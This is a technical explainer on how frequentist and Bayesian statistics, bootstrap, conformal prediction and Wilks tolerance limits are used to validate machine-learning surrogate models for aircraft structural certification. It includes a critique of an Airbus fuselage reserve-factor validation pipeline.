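# Frequentist and Bayesian validation of machine-learning models in safety-critical industry: what each can guarantee

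## Two meanings of a 95% claim about a model

Validation means showing, with evidence, how far engineers can rely on a model's predictions for a stated use. In safety-critical industries such as aviation, this evidence usually has to satisfy an outside authority before the model enters service. For a model that learned its behavior from data, much of the evidence is statistical, and statisticians have two established ways of producing it, frequentist and Bayesian. Both can lead to a 95% claim about the model. In a frequentist claim, 95% is how often the procedure would succeed over many repetitions, while in a Bayesian claim it is the probability assigned to a statement about the unknown quantity itself.

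### Certification and the learned component

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, adopts a general definition of certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets its requirements. Under the European aviation regulation on EUR-Lex, an authority issues a certificate after recognizing, through an appropriate assessment, that an aircraft, a part or an organization complies with the rules. The same article distinguishes this from a declaration, which a company makes on its sole responsibility.

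For ordinary aircraft software, engineers write requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and justify every step. A reviewer can then trace any line of code back to a requirement. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, "those links are broken" when training produces the component. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can trace a given weight to a requirement. Engineers can still apply much of the usual checking to the chip and the program that carry out the arithmetic, but those checks don't cover the behaviour that the weights produce.

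The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes training examples as taking the place of the written specification. Nobody can collect an example for every possible input, so that specification always has gaps. Mathematical proofs about a network's behavior exist only for narrow properties, and the methods do not scale to large networks. Verification is therefore "forced to rely on testing", including testing to estimate error rates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly holds that a model's behavior is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it, and that applicants should provide more evidence when the safety impact is greater.

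An example from aircraft design is *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), in which a team from Airbus and several Spanish institutions trained a network to predict how close fuselage panels come to failing. The network's 26 inputs describe the loads, the maneuver and the place on the aircraft. Its six outputs are reserve factors, one for each way a panel can fail, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (extremely low risk). Such a network is a surrogate model, a fast learned substitute for a slow simulation or a costly experiment. Understating a reserve factor makes the design over-cautious, but overstating one is worse because it makes a weak panel look strong.

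### Training, calibration and test data

Engineers start with labeled examples, which are inputs whose correct outputs they already know. They divide these examples into separate sets because a model's performance on the data used to build it is a poor guide to its performance on other data.

An algorithm adjusts the network's weights step by step until the outputs for the training examples are close to the labels. A network with more weights than the problem needs can also fit chance features of those examples (overfitting), and its error on them is then far lower than its error on new cases will be.

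The test set is meant to reveal overfitting. A common split uses 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing, but which examples go into each set matters more than the percentages. Lacasa and colleagues warn that test cases almost identical to training cases will hide overfitting, and that test cases from one small region of the inputs measure the network's performance only in that region. The averages that engineers use to rescale the inputs also have to come from the training data alone, or information about the test set leaks into the model.

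The calibration set sits between the two. It is labeled data that engineers keep out of training and use to set the width of the intervals around the network's predictions. Widths based on the network's errors on its training data would be too narrow. Deliu and Liseo (2025) explain in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* that the calibration cases and the future case can be treated alike because the fitting procedure has seen none of them. The National Academies report that calibration needs comparatively little data, provided the data resemble what the system will encounter in service, and recommend that a separate team collect the data for verification. A case that has helped set an interval's width can no longer serve as an independent check on it. The same is true of a test set once engineers have used its results to adjust the model.

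All this assumes that the network does not change after the test. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change in operation, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It regards safety assurance for learning systems as a research topic. The statistics below concern learned systems.

### The error of one prediction and the rate of dangerous failures

In an example with invented numbers, engineers run the network on 100 held-out load cases for a single panel and a single failure mode, column buckling, and compare its outputs with the labels. The network overstates the reserve factor by 0.02 on average, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.10.

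A stress engineer who enters a new load case and reads off a reserve factor of 1.50 wants to know how far the true value may lie from 1.50, which requires a bound on the error of one prediction. An authority may care more about the failure rate, meaning how often the network overstates the reserve factor by more than the design can absorb (say, 0.30) over all the load cases that the panel will meet.

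A bound of one kind does not imply a bound of the other. An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time misses it one time in twenty, and we cannot tell from the 95% how large those misses are or whether they fall on the dangerous side. One way to estimate how often large errors occur is to assume that errors follow a normal distribution. In the example, an overstatement above 0.30 would then be at least 2.8 standard deviations from the average and happen about once in 390 cases. That rate comes from the assumption, and a sample of 100 cases can hardly confirm it, because about three samples in four would contain no such failure. Lacasa and colleagues caution that errors in industrial problems often do not follow a normal distribution, since a network can do very well on most inputs and badly on the few where the physics is hardest or the training data thinnest.

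Another difference is that nobody can directly observe the failure rate, which is one fixed number, whereas engineers can eventually find the reserve factor for the next load case by running the slow simulation. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call uncertainty about the first kind of quantity inference uncertainty and uncertainty about the second predictive uncertainty. They point out that only predictive uncertainty can be checked directly, by waiting for the new value and seeing whether the interval contains it.

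### Two readings of probability

Let $\theta$ be the network's true average overstatement for this panel over all the load cases it could meet, and let $D$ be the 100 results.

For a frequentist, $\theta$ is an unknown constant, and only the data are random. Another draw of 100 load cases would have given slightly different results, and so a slightly different interval. Probability is the rate at which something happens over such repetitions. Since $\theta$ is the same in every repetition, it makes no sense to ask for the probability that $\theta$ lies between two given numbers.

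For a Bayesian, the data are fixed, since the engineers have them on the desk, and the uncertainty is about $\theta$. The engineers write down a prior, a probability distribution for $\theta$ before the results come in, and a statistical model $p(D\mid\theta)$ of how likely the results would be for each value of $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the results:

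$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

In the Bayesian interpretation, we can ask how probable it is that $\theta$ lies between two given numbers. The answer depends on the prior and the model as well as the data.

Both readings remain in use. Haußmann and colleagues observe that particle physicists have mostly reported frequentist intervals and cosmologists mostly Bayesian ones. Deliu and Liseo doubt that the dispute will end or that it should.

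### The 95% written out

A confidence interval for $\theta$ comes from a recipe. If the errors are independent and normal and their standard deviation $\sigma$ is known, the recipe for $N$ cases is the observed average plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. That gives $0.02 \pm 0.0196$, or 0.000 to 0.040 after rounding. In full:

If engineers repeatedly drew sets of 100 load cases for this panel and used the same method to calculate an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the network's true average overstatement. The set they actually drew gave an interval of 0.000 to 0.040.

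The 95% is a property of the procedure, and it holds only if the assumptions about the errors are correct and engineers draw the load cases from the same population that the claim is about. It requires no prior, but it doesn't show whether this particular draw was one of the unlucky ones.

A credible interval for the same $\theta$ holds 95% of the posterior probability:

> Given these 100 results, the prior and the assumption that the errors are normally distributed, there is a 95% probability that the network's average overstatement for this panel lies between these two numbers.

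The endpoints of the Bayesian interval depend on the prior. A flat prior, which favors no value of $\theta$ over another, gives 0.000 to 0.040, the same endpoints as the confidence interval but with a different meaning. Suppose instead that the engineers have validated the network on similar panels, found almost no average error there, and therefore choose a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The interval becomes −0.004 to 0.024, so the worst plausible average overstatement falls by 40% without any new load cases. This reduction is legitimate if the other panels are a good guide, because it draws on knowledge that the confidence interval doesn't use, but otherwise it makes the network look safer than it is. With a lot of data, the prior's influence fades and the two intervals generally converge, provided that the statistical model is right.

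Neither interval answers the stress engineer, who asked about one load case and not about an average. For that there is the prediction interval. Under the same normal assumptions its half-width is $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{1+1/N}$, about 0.197, and after correction for the average overstatement a network output of 1.50 turns into the range 1.28 to 1.68:

The interval, built from 100 load cases, runs from 1.28 to 1.68. If engineers many times drew 100 load cases, built an interval from them and then drew one new case, the interval would contain the panel's reserve factor in the new case about 95% of the time.

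The interval for an individual prediction's error is ten times as wide as the confidence interval for the average error. More data make the estimate of the average more precise but don't reduce the scatter of individual errors around it, so anyone who quotes the confidence interval as the likely error of the next prediction understates that error tenfold. The 100 cases served here as a calibration set, so checking the finished interval would require fresh test data.

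The prediction interval has a Bayesian form as well. Deliu and Liseo set the two side by side. With $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ for the cases already seen, $Y_{n+1}$ for the new one and $C$ for the interval, the frequentist requirement is

$$P\,(Y_{n+1} \in C) \ge 0.95,$$

where the probability runs over the old cases and the new one together. The Bayesian requirement is

$$P\,(Y_{n+1} \in C \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_n) \ge 0.95,$$

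where the old cases stay as they are and the probability comes from the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the model's forecasts over the posterior. In the example the prior that shifted the credible interval so much barely matters here: the range moves from 1.28–1.68 to 1.29–1.69, because the scatter of single errors swamps any doubt about their average.

The frequentist claim assumes that the new load case comes from the same source as the old ones. Assuming a normal curve is convenient but unnecessary, since conformal prediction, a method that ranks calibration errors, doesn't need it. The 95% is also an average over load cases, so higher coverage in gentle cruise can offset lower coverage in hard landings. The Bayesian 95% is a probability for the particular load case being predicted, given the prior and the model.

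All of these sentences assume that the labels are correct. If the labels come from a simulation, the 95% applies to the model's agreement with the simulation, not to the simulation's agreement with the metal.

In practice, people confuse the two meanings. Lacasa and colleagues, whose pipeline relies on frequentist tools, attach a 95% confidence interval to a measured input. They treat the true value as a random variable and say it has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is the meaning of a Bayesian credible interval. This confusion does little harm in a research paper, but in a certification file it could hide a prior that nobody has examined.

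An authority that approves many components has good reason to care about long-run rates, because a sound procedure fixes how often the intervals the authority accepts will be wrong. The engineer who signs off one panel, with 100 results and years of data on its neighbors, wants a probability that uses all of that evidence, and only the Bayesian statements have that form. Drug regulators already face this choice. Deliu and Liseo note that trials under the US Food and Drug Administration must show frequentist control of errors even when their design is Bayesian. A certification authority likewise has to decide which of these statements to accept as evidence for a network that predicts the strength of a fuselage.

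## A frequentist validation procedure for aircraft structures, step by step

Aviation has no agreed definition of a certifiable validation protocol for surrogate models. Lacasa and colleagues wrote their protocol to fill that gap, and they demonstrate it on a network that predicts the strength of fuselage panels. Airbus already uses many surrogate models in its engineering work, according to Grihon's *Surrogate Models at Airbus*, which calls their verification and validation a particularly sensitive topic. Some of the same researchers have since built a similar pipeline for wing parts, described in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025).

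The procedure has ten steps. In the first five, engineers start with raw data, split it, train the network, and measure its overall error. In step six they look for inputs at which the errors are larger, and in step seven they do the same for outputs. In step eight they examine which inputs the network relies on. In step nine they use these findings to improve the data or the model, which usually means going back to an earlier step. In step ten they build prediction intervals and check them.

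### Reserve factors near 1

*GTApprox* (2016), a paper on surrogate-modeling software, defines a reserve factor in the simplest case as the stress a part can bear divided by the stress the load applies. A panel with a reserve factor below 1 is too weak for the load. If the network predicts 1.05 for a panel whose true value is 0.95, a panel that should fail passes. An error of the same size at a reserve factor of 4 doesn't change the decision.

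The software's developers used it to build an earlier surrogate for composite panels, which went into the early sizing of the Airbus A350. Their accuracy target required an error below 5% for at least 95% of the cases with reserve factors close to 1. The model also had to predict reliably whether a design's reserve factor was above or below 1. The 95% in Lacasa and colleagues' intervals is a share of all cases, not just those close to 1.

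### Checking the split

Before measuring any error, the engineers check that the test set is a fair test of the network. One criterion is whether the test inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The network interpolates between known cases inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. The criterion is harder to meet when the network has more input variables, because new points then fall outside the hull more often.

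The team also divides the input space into boxes, called voxels, and uses the distances between points to flag places where data are scarce. But cutting each of the 26 inputs in half already makes 67 million boxes, and most of them will be empty in any realistic dataset, so in practice engineers can run the check thoroughly only on a few inputs at a time.

### The overall error and its shape

On about a million test points, the network reaches an $R^2$ of 0.999. With $y_i$ for the true reserve factor, $\tilde y_i$ for the predicted one and $\bar y$ for the average of the true ones,

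$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\tilde y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 0.999 means that the typical error is about 3% of the standard deviation of the reserve factors. The network is very accurate on average, but its errors on some cases can be much larger. For example, if the standard deviation is 1, $R^2$ would still be 0.999 for a network that is perfect on 990,000 cases and typically wrong by 0.3 on the other 10,000.

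Squaring the errors also removes their sign, so the engineers then look at the residuals, each of which is a prediction minus the true value. A positive residual is an overstatement, which is the dangerous kind of error.

A formula for the distribution of the residuals would let engineers calculate how often an error of a given size occurs. Lacasa and colleagues tried the Gaussian (normal) distribution, the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. None fits the errors across the whole range. The team then sorted the test cases into ten bins by reserve factor and checked each curve in each bin with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the actual errors and the fitted curve. The Gaussian passed only for reserve factors below 2.25, and the Laplace and Cauchy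 also passed only in restricted ranges. Johnson's SU distribution, which has adjustable skew and tails, did better but failed in the highest bins. The team uses it to flag outliers for engineers to examine.

The Gaussian passed in a range that includes the dangerous end of the scale, but a pass means only that the data did not contradict the curve, and the test is least sensitive in the tails, where the large overstatements are. The test is also too lenient when the curve's parameters come from the same residuals, as they appear to here, but with very large samples it rejects curves that are only slightly wrong. Neither a pass nor a rejection is a good basis for calculating the rate of rare errors, and it is safer to take the width of an interval directly from the residuals.

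### The bootstrap

A statistic calculated from a finite set of residuals would be a little different with another set. The bootstrap estimates this variation without assuming a normal distribution. From $N$ residuals, a computer draws $N$ at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the statistic, such as the 97.5th percentile, on this new set and repeats the process many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a 95% bootstrap confidence interval.

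This is a frequentist method that uses resampling because repeated draws would be too expensive. It cannot reveal kinds of error absent from the original set. It also treats the cases as independent, but load cases from neighboring panels in the same maneuver may well not be, since a network that is wrong on one will tend to be wrong on the others. If the cases are dependent in this way, the bootstrap interval is too narrow.

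### Looking for regions with larger errors

In step six, the engineers group the residuals by one input at a time. For a categorical input, such as the stringer (a lengthwise stiffener of the fuselage skin), each category is a group. For a numerical input, such as a load, they divide its range into bins. Analysis of variance tests whether the average residual differs between groups by more than chance would explain, and Levene's test does the same for the spread.

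A few stringers had a far larger spread of errors than the rest (p < 0.005). An engineer can respond by collecting more data for those stringers or by checking whether their physics is unusual. For one of the loads, the residuals showed no linear trend (p = 0.59), but their averages differed between bins (p = 0.01), which a check for trends alone would have missed.

That p-value could be due to chance, though. If engineers test all 26 inputs and none of them matters, the chance that at least one p-value will be 0.01 or lower is about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it is 74%. Missing a real problem is more dangerous than a false alarm, and in a region with only ten test cases, engineers would miss errors 50% larger than elsewhere about half the time or more.

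Large errors may also depend on a combination of inputs. The team tabulated stringers against frames (the crosswise stiffeners) to show which failure mode has the largest relative error at each crossing. But 26 inputs have 67 million possible combinations, and Lacasa and colleagues call testing them all hopeless. They suggest that engineers choose which ones to test by expert judgment or from the results of step eight.

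Step seven is to sort the residuals by output. The errors are more scattered at high reserve factors than at low ones. This is better than the reverse, because a panel with a large reserve can tolerate a larger error. But because the scatter varies, a single interval width for all predictions will be too wide for weak panels and too narrow for strong ones.

### Explaining and improving the network

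Step eight uses permutation feature importance. The engineers shuffle one input's values among the test cases, keep everything else unchanged, and measure how much the error grows. A large increase means the network relies heavily on that input, and a stress engineer should be able to explain why. But when inputs are strongly correlated, shuffling one of them creates load cases that no aircraft could experience, which makes the ranking of inputs harder to interpret.

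In step nine, the team plots training and test error against the amount of training data. If the test error is still falling as data is added, more data should help. If both errors have leveled off at a high value, the network is probably too simple. The engineers can also change the loss function. Dividing each error by the true reserve factor makes an error of 0.1 count as 10% at a reserve factor of 1 and as 2% at 5, so training favors accuracy on weak panels. They can also add a penalty that keeps the correlations among the six predicted reserve factors close to the real ones. At this stage the engineers also decide where the network may be used.

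Each round of adjustment makes the test set less independent, so the final check in step ten needs cases that were not used in any earlier round.

### From residuals to intervals

Step ten starts with a global uncertainty model, which gives every prediction the same margins. The engineers calculate the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the residuals in the calibration set. In the earlier example of 100 load cases, these would be about −0.18 and 0.22 if the errors were normally distributed. The true value is the prediction minus the residual, so an output of 1.50 becomes the interval 1.28 to 1.68. The largest overestimates set the lower end. Lacasa and colleagues average each percentile over bootstrap samples. For a more cautious interval, they suggest using the lower end of the bootstrap interval for the 2.5th percentile and the upper end of the one for the 97.5th.

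The regional models, which the team calls mesoscopic, apply the same calculation to part of the data. There are 26 input-based models, one for each input, and each takes its percentiles from calibration cases with a similar value of that input. An output-based model takes them from cases with a similar reserve factor.

The preprint is inconsistent about which reserve factor its output-based model uses. The text defines the model by the true value, while a figure caption defines it by the predicted value. Only the caption's version can work in service, because an engineer with a new load case has only the prediction. Suppose the network predicts 1.4 for a panel whose true value is 0.9. If errors are grouped by true value, this one is counted with the weak panels, but the engineer would look up the margin for 1.4. Grouping errors by predicted value includes this one in the margin the engineer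 would use.

The team then counts how many validation cases fall inside the intervals. The 95% bootstrap interval for coverage is 94.63% to 95.44% for the global model, 94.77% to 95.56% for the output-based model, and 94.68% to 95.09% for a model based on one load. All three contain the target. Their widths suggest that this check used far fewer cases than the $R^2$ calculation did. A million independent cases would give an interval less than 0.1 percentage points wide, but the global model's interval is 0.81 points wide, which is the width expected from about 11,000 cases.

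The pass criterion used by Lacasa and colleagues is weak. It requires either coverage of at least 95% or a bootstrap interval for coverage that contains 95%. The second option makes it easier to pass with a small validation set, because less data gives a wider interval. A model that covers only 91 of 100 cases has a confidence interval of roughly 84% to 96%, so it passes. A stricter authority could require the lower end of the interval to reach the minimum coverage it will accept.

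### The rule that combines the intervals

Each reserve factor now has 28 prediction intervals: one global, one output-based and 26 input-based. The preprint combines them by intersection, keeping only the values that lie in all 28, and calls this "the most conservative approach". It also mentions the alternative of intersecting only the global and output-based intervals.

In statistics, a conservative interval is one that errs on the side of being too wide. An intersection can never be wider than the narrowest interval in it, and it misses the true value whenever any one of them does. Its coverage can therefore only stay the same or fall. If each of $k$ intervals misses 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, so

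$$P(\text{all } k \text{ intervals contain } Y) \ge 1 - 0.05\,k.$$

The guarantee is 90% for two intervals and falls to zero at 20, so there is none for 28. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give the same bound and say that the intersection typically has inadequate coverage. They also show that if two intervals each have exactly 95% coverage, their intersection covers between 90% and 95%.

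The real loss is probably much smaller than the bound allows, because all the intervals surround the same prediction and tend to miss the true value in the same cases. Where the loss occurs matters more. In an example with invented numbers, errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for the 90% of load cases that are easy and 0.20 for the 10% that are hard. The global model and the regional model each cover 95% of all cases.

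| Load cases | Global | Regional | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: margin | ±0.19 | ±0.16 | ±0.16 | ±0.19 |
| Easy: coverage | 98% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Hard: margin | ±0.19 | ±0.39 | ±0.19 | ±0.39 |
| Hard: coverage | 66% | 95% | 66% | 95% |
| All cases: coverage | 95% | 95% | 92% | 98% |

Overall coverage falls by only three points, but in the hard cases it drops from 95% with the regional model to 66% with the intersection. These cases need wider margins, which the regional model provides and the intersection removes. In about one hard case in six, the true reserve factor would be below the lower end of the interval.

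Lacasa and colleagues report coverage for the separate models but not for the combined interval, so their results don't show how much coverage the combined interval loses. The simplest test would be to count how often the combined interval contains the true value in fresh data, both overall and in the regions flagged in steps six and seven.

Engineers could repair the rule in several ways. Taking the union keeps at least the coverage of the best single interval, but with 28 intervals the result may be too wide to be useful. Another option is to keep the intersection and raise the coverage of each interval. A combined guarantee of 95% would require each of the 28 to have a coverage of about 99.8%, or one miss in 560 cases, and few regions have enough calibration data for that. Gasparin and Ramdas propose a majority vote, which keeps the values that lie in more than half of the intervals. It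 guarantees 90% coverage for any number of 95% intervals, but with only two it is the same as the intersection. Perhaps the most natural repair is to calibrate each region separately and use only that region's interval. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method adapted to small calibration sets.

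### The misses

The percentile method puts roughly half of an interval's misses on each side, so even when coverage is exactly 95%, the panel is weaker than the lower end of the interval in about one case in forty. That balance holds over all cases together, but in a region where the network tends to overstate strength, most of the misses could be on the dangerous side.

The size of the misses depends on the tails of the error distribution. Suppose three networks have Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy errors, and each has a symmetric interval that covers exactly 95% of cases. An error more than twice the margin would occur about once in 11,000 cases with the Gaussian, once in 400 with the Laplace and once in 40 with the Cauchy. A coverage test cannot distinguish these networks, and because the fits failed, none of the three rates can be assumed for the fuselage network.

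An engineer who clears a panel also needs all six of its reserve factors to be right. If the interval for each factor has 95% coverage, all six intervals are guaranteed to be correct together only at least 70% of the time. The true figure is likely to be higher because the failure modes are physically related, but it has to be measured separately.

Lacasa and colleagues describe their statistical validation as "eminently frequentist" and say that further work should include Bayesian methods as well.

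## How conformal prediction guarantees coverage, and over what it averages

The fuselage team took its margins from percentiles of the calibration errors and then checked the coverage on other data. Conformal prediction uses almost the same calculation, but its intervals are proven to reach the stated coverage on average, for any error distribution and any model. Vovk and his collaborators developed the theory over decades, as Angelopoulos and Bates recount in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), and Lei, Wasserman and colleagues later popularized it in the United States. How useful the guarantee is to an engineer with one calibration set and one load case depends on what it averages over.

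### The split conformal algorithm

Engineers mostly use split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set apart from the training data. It has five steps:

1. Train the model on the training set and then freeze it.
2. For each of the $n$ calibration cases, calculate a score that measures how wrong the model is. For a model $\hat f$ that predicts a single number, the usual score is the absolute error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
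3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05 for 95% coverage, and find the score $q$ in position
$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$
where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input $x$, report the interval from $\hat f(x) - q$ to $\hat f(x) + q$.

The interval contains every value whose score would be at most $q$, so the choice of score determines the interval's shape. If the score is the signed overstatement, $\hat f(x_i) - y_i$, the interval has only a lower bound, and the 5% allowance for misses applies entirely to dangerous errors, where the true value falls below that bound. Engineers can also divide each error by an estimate of the typical error for similar inputs, which widens the intervals where the model is less accurate.

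The $n+1$ in step four makes the intervals slightly wider than a plain percentile would. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the formula gives 90.9, so engineers take the 91st score. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the plain percentile, here the 90th score, can leave average coverage just below the target (89.1% in this example), whereas the corrected position never lets it fall below.

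When the calibration set is too small, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the only valid interval is infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases, a 99% interval needs 99, and a 99.9% interval needs 999. Using the largest available score instead makes the interval finite but loses the guarantee.

### The proof by ranks

Suppose that engineers have 19 calibration errors and the largest is 0.21. The error on the next case will be the 20th. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't change when their order does, the new error is no more likely to be the largest than any of the other 19. The chance that it exceeds 0.21 is therefore at most 1 in 20, so an interval of ±0.21 around the next prediction will contain the true value with a probability of at least 95%.

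The general proof is the same argument with other ranks. The engineers fixed the model before they looked at the calibration cases, so the $n$ calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable as well. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at most $q$ exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, so

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

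Ties can only raise this probability, because a new score equal to $q$ still counts as covered.

Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, which gives an upper limit as well:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y_{n+1} \in C) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower limit on coverage requires only exchangeability, but the upper limit also requires that no scores are tied. Ties can arise when a model's errors are often exactly zero or when labels are rounded to one decimal place, and they can push coverage well above the upper limit. The extra coverage is safe, but the intervals may be wider than necessary.

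The proof does not require the model to be accurate. Good and bad models both get 95% coverage, but a bad model's intervals are wider. The proof does not apply if engineers calibrate on training data, or if conditions in service differ from those in the calibration set.

### Three kinds of coverage

The probability in the proof is a long-run average over draws of both the calibration set and the new case, called marginal coverage. In practice, engineers draw one calibration set and use the resulting predictor for years. That predictor's long-run coverage over new cases, called calibration-conditional coverage, may be higher or lower than 95%. Input-conditional coverage is the coverage at one input or within one region of inputs.

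| Coverage | What stays fixed | What the average runs over | What engineers can guarantee without assuming a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing | Calibration sets and new cases | At least 95%, if the data are exchangeable |
| Calibration-conditional | The calibration set | New cases | A chosen minimum with a chosen confidence, if the data are independent |
| Input-conditional | The input or region | Calibration sets and outputs | At least 95% in groups defined in advance, but not at every input |

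High coverage on easy cases can offset very low coverage on hard ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

For certification, calibration-conditional coverage matters more than marginal coverage, because an authority approves one predictor, built from one calibration set. Marginal coverage averages over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, so it can meet the target even when the approved predictor's own coverage falls below it.

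### The coverage of one calibration set

The spread between calibration sets follows a known distribution. Let $F(s)$ be the share of all possible cases with a score of at most $s$. The coverage of the finished predictor is then $C = F(q)$. If the scores are continuous, applying $F$ to a randomly drawn score gives a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So $C$ behaves like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform random numbers, and that has a Beta distribution:

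$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the same number as in the rank proof. This result requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, engineers use the 91st smallest score as the threshold. Coverage then follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 45% of calibration sets give a predictor that covers less than 90% of new cases, and 5% give one that covers less than about 85%. An engineer with a single calibration set can't tell from the guarantee whether its predictor falls short of the target.

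The remedy is to take a higher score. Coverage is at least $c$ exactly when fewer than $k$ of the calibration scores fall below the level that a share $c$ of all cases stay under. The number that do is binomial, so

$$P(C \ge c) = P\big(\text{Bin}(n, c) \le k-1\big).$$

For $n = 100$ and $c = 0.90$, the 95th score gives a confidence of 94.2% and the 96th gives 97.6%. Engineers who want to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage therefore need the 96th score, which raises the average coverage to 95%. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals become about a fifth wider. With 1,000 cases, the same requirement moves the choice only from the 901st score to the 916th and widens the intervals by about 5%.

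Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved this binomial condition and also gave a simpler bound: the miss rate exceeds $\alpha + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. For the 91st score out of 100, the simpler bound guarantees only 78% coverage with 95% confidence, compared with about 85% from the exact calculation.

### A proposal for small calibration sets

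Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, whose calibration by region was described earlier as a way to repair the fuselage intervals, build their method around this. A large dataset can still leave only a few dozen cases for one part of an aircraft, and the spread in coverage is widest there. The engineer states a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level, and a program finds the lowest position $k$ that satisfies both. The program can also calculate the minimum coverage an existing predictor supports, or the number of calibration cases required for a desired minimum.

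Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues tested the method on simulated errors, the absolute values of normally distributed numbers. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate each predictor's true coverage exactly. They ran 10,000 calibrations with 1,000 cases each and another 10,000 with 100 cases each. The spread of coverage matched the Beta distribution in both settings. With 100 cases, about 46% of the ordinary predictors had less than 90% coverage and about 10% had less than 86%. The new rule shifted the whole distribution upward, so that at least 95% of predictors reached the minimum coverage.

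The simulation confirms the algebra, but it provides little evidence about real aircraft data, where neighboring load cases may not be independent. The guarantee is also less new than it appears in the preprint, since it is the same condition that Vovk proved in 2012. The preprint contributes a procedure, with software, that engineers can use to apply the condition.

The main equation in the text has a misprint that sets the probability of falling below the minimum coverage to the confidence level (95%) instead of the remaining 5%. The appendix has the correct version for an existing predictor. With 100 cases and a 90% minimum, implementing the printed equation leads to the 86th score, which has only a 7% chance of reaching the minimum.

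Calibrating several regions lowers the confidence that all of them reach their minimum coverage. If each of ten independent regions has 95% confidence of reaching its minimum, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. For 95% confidence in all ten together, each region needs about 99.5%.

*Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Jia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much coverage can vary in practice. Its models predicted the drag of car bodies, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 500 random splits of 400 cars into 200 for calibration and 200 for evaluation, coverage averaged 89.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Pooling errors from five models, each tested on cars it had not trained on, reduced the standard deviation to 3.1 points, which is almost exactly what chance should produce with 200 calibration cases and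 200 evaluation cases. A standard deviation of 10.4 points is more than three times as large, so the size of the calibration set can't fully explain it.

### Wilks's tolerance limits and the 59-run rule

Statisticians were making this kind of claim long before machine learning. A tolerance limit bounds at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. In 1941 Samuel Wilks showed how to get one from a ranked sample without knowing the distribution. In an early comparison of such intervals, Proschan distinguished intervals that contain a given proportion of the population on average from intervals that contain at least that proportion in a stated share of repeated samples. Marginal coverage corresponds to the first type and calibration-conditional coverage to the second.

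The simplest of Wilks's limits is the largest value in the sample. It fails to cover 95% of the population only if every one of the $n$ values falls in the lower 95%, which has a probability of $0.95^n$. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05:

$$0.95^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 58.4.$$

So 59 values are enough for a "95/95" claim. Nuclear engineers use this rule when they simulate reactor accidents. They run the simulation 59 times with the uncertain inputs drawn at random, and use the highest result as the bound on, for example, the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which matters when there are dozens of inputs and each run takes a lot of computing time. Entropic Thoughts' *Wilks’ Tolerance Intervals*, an introduction to the method, cites a 2019 paper by Porter in *Annals of Nuclear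 Energy* on its use with computational tools.

The example of 19 errors also used the largest value to support a 95% claim, but 19 cases are enough only for 95% coverage on average. In about 38% of samples of that size, the largest error covers less than 95% of future cases. It takes 59 cases to bring that share below 5%.

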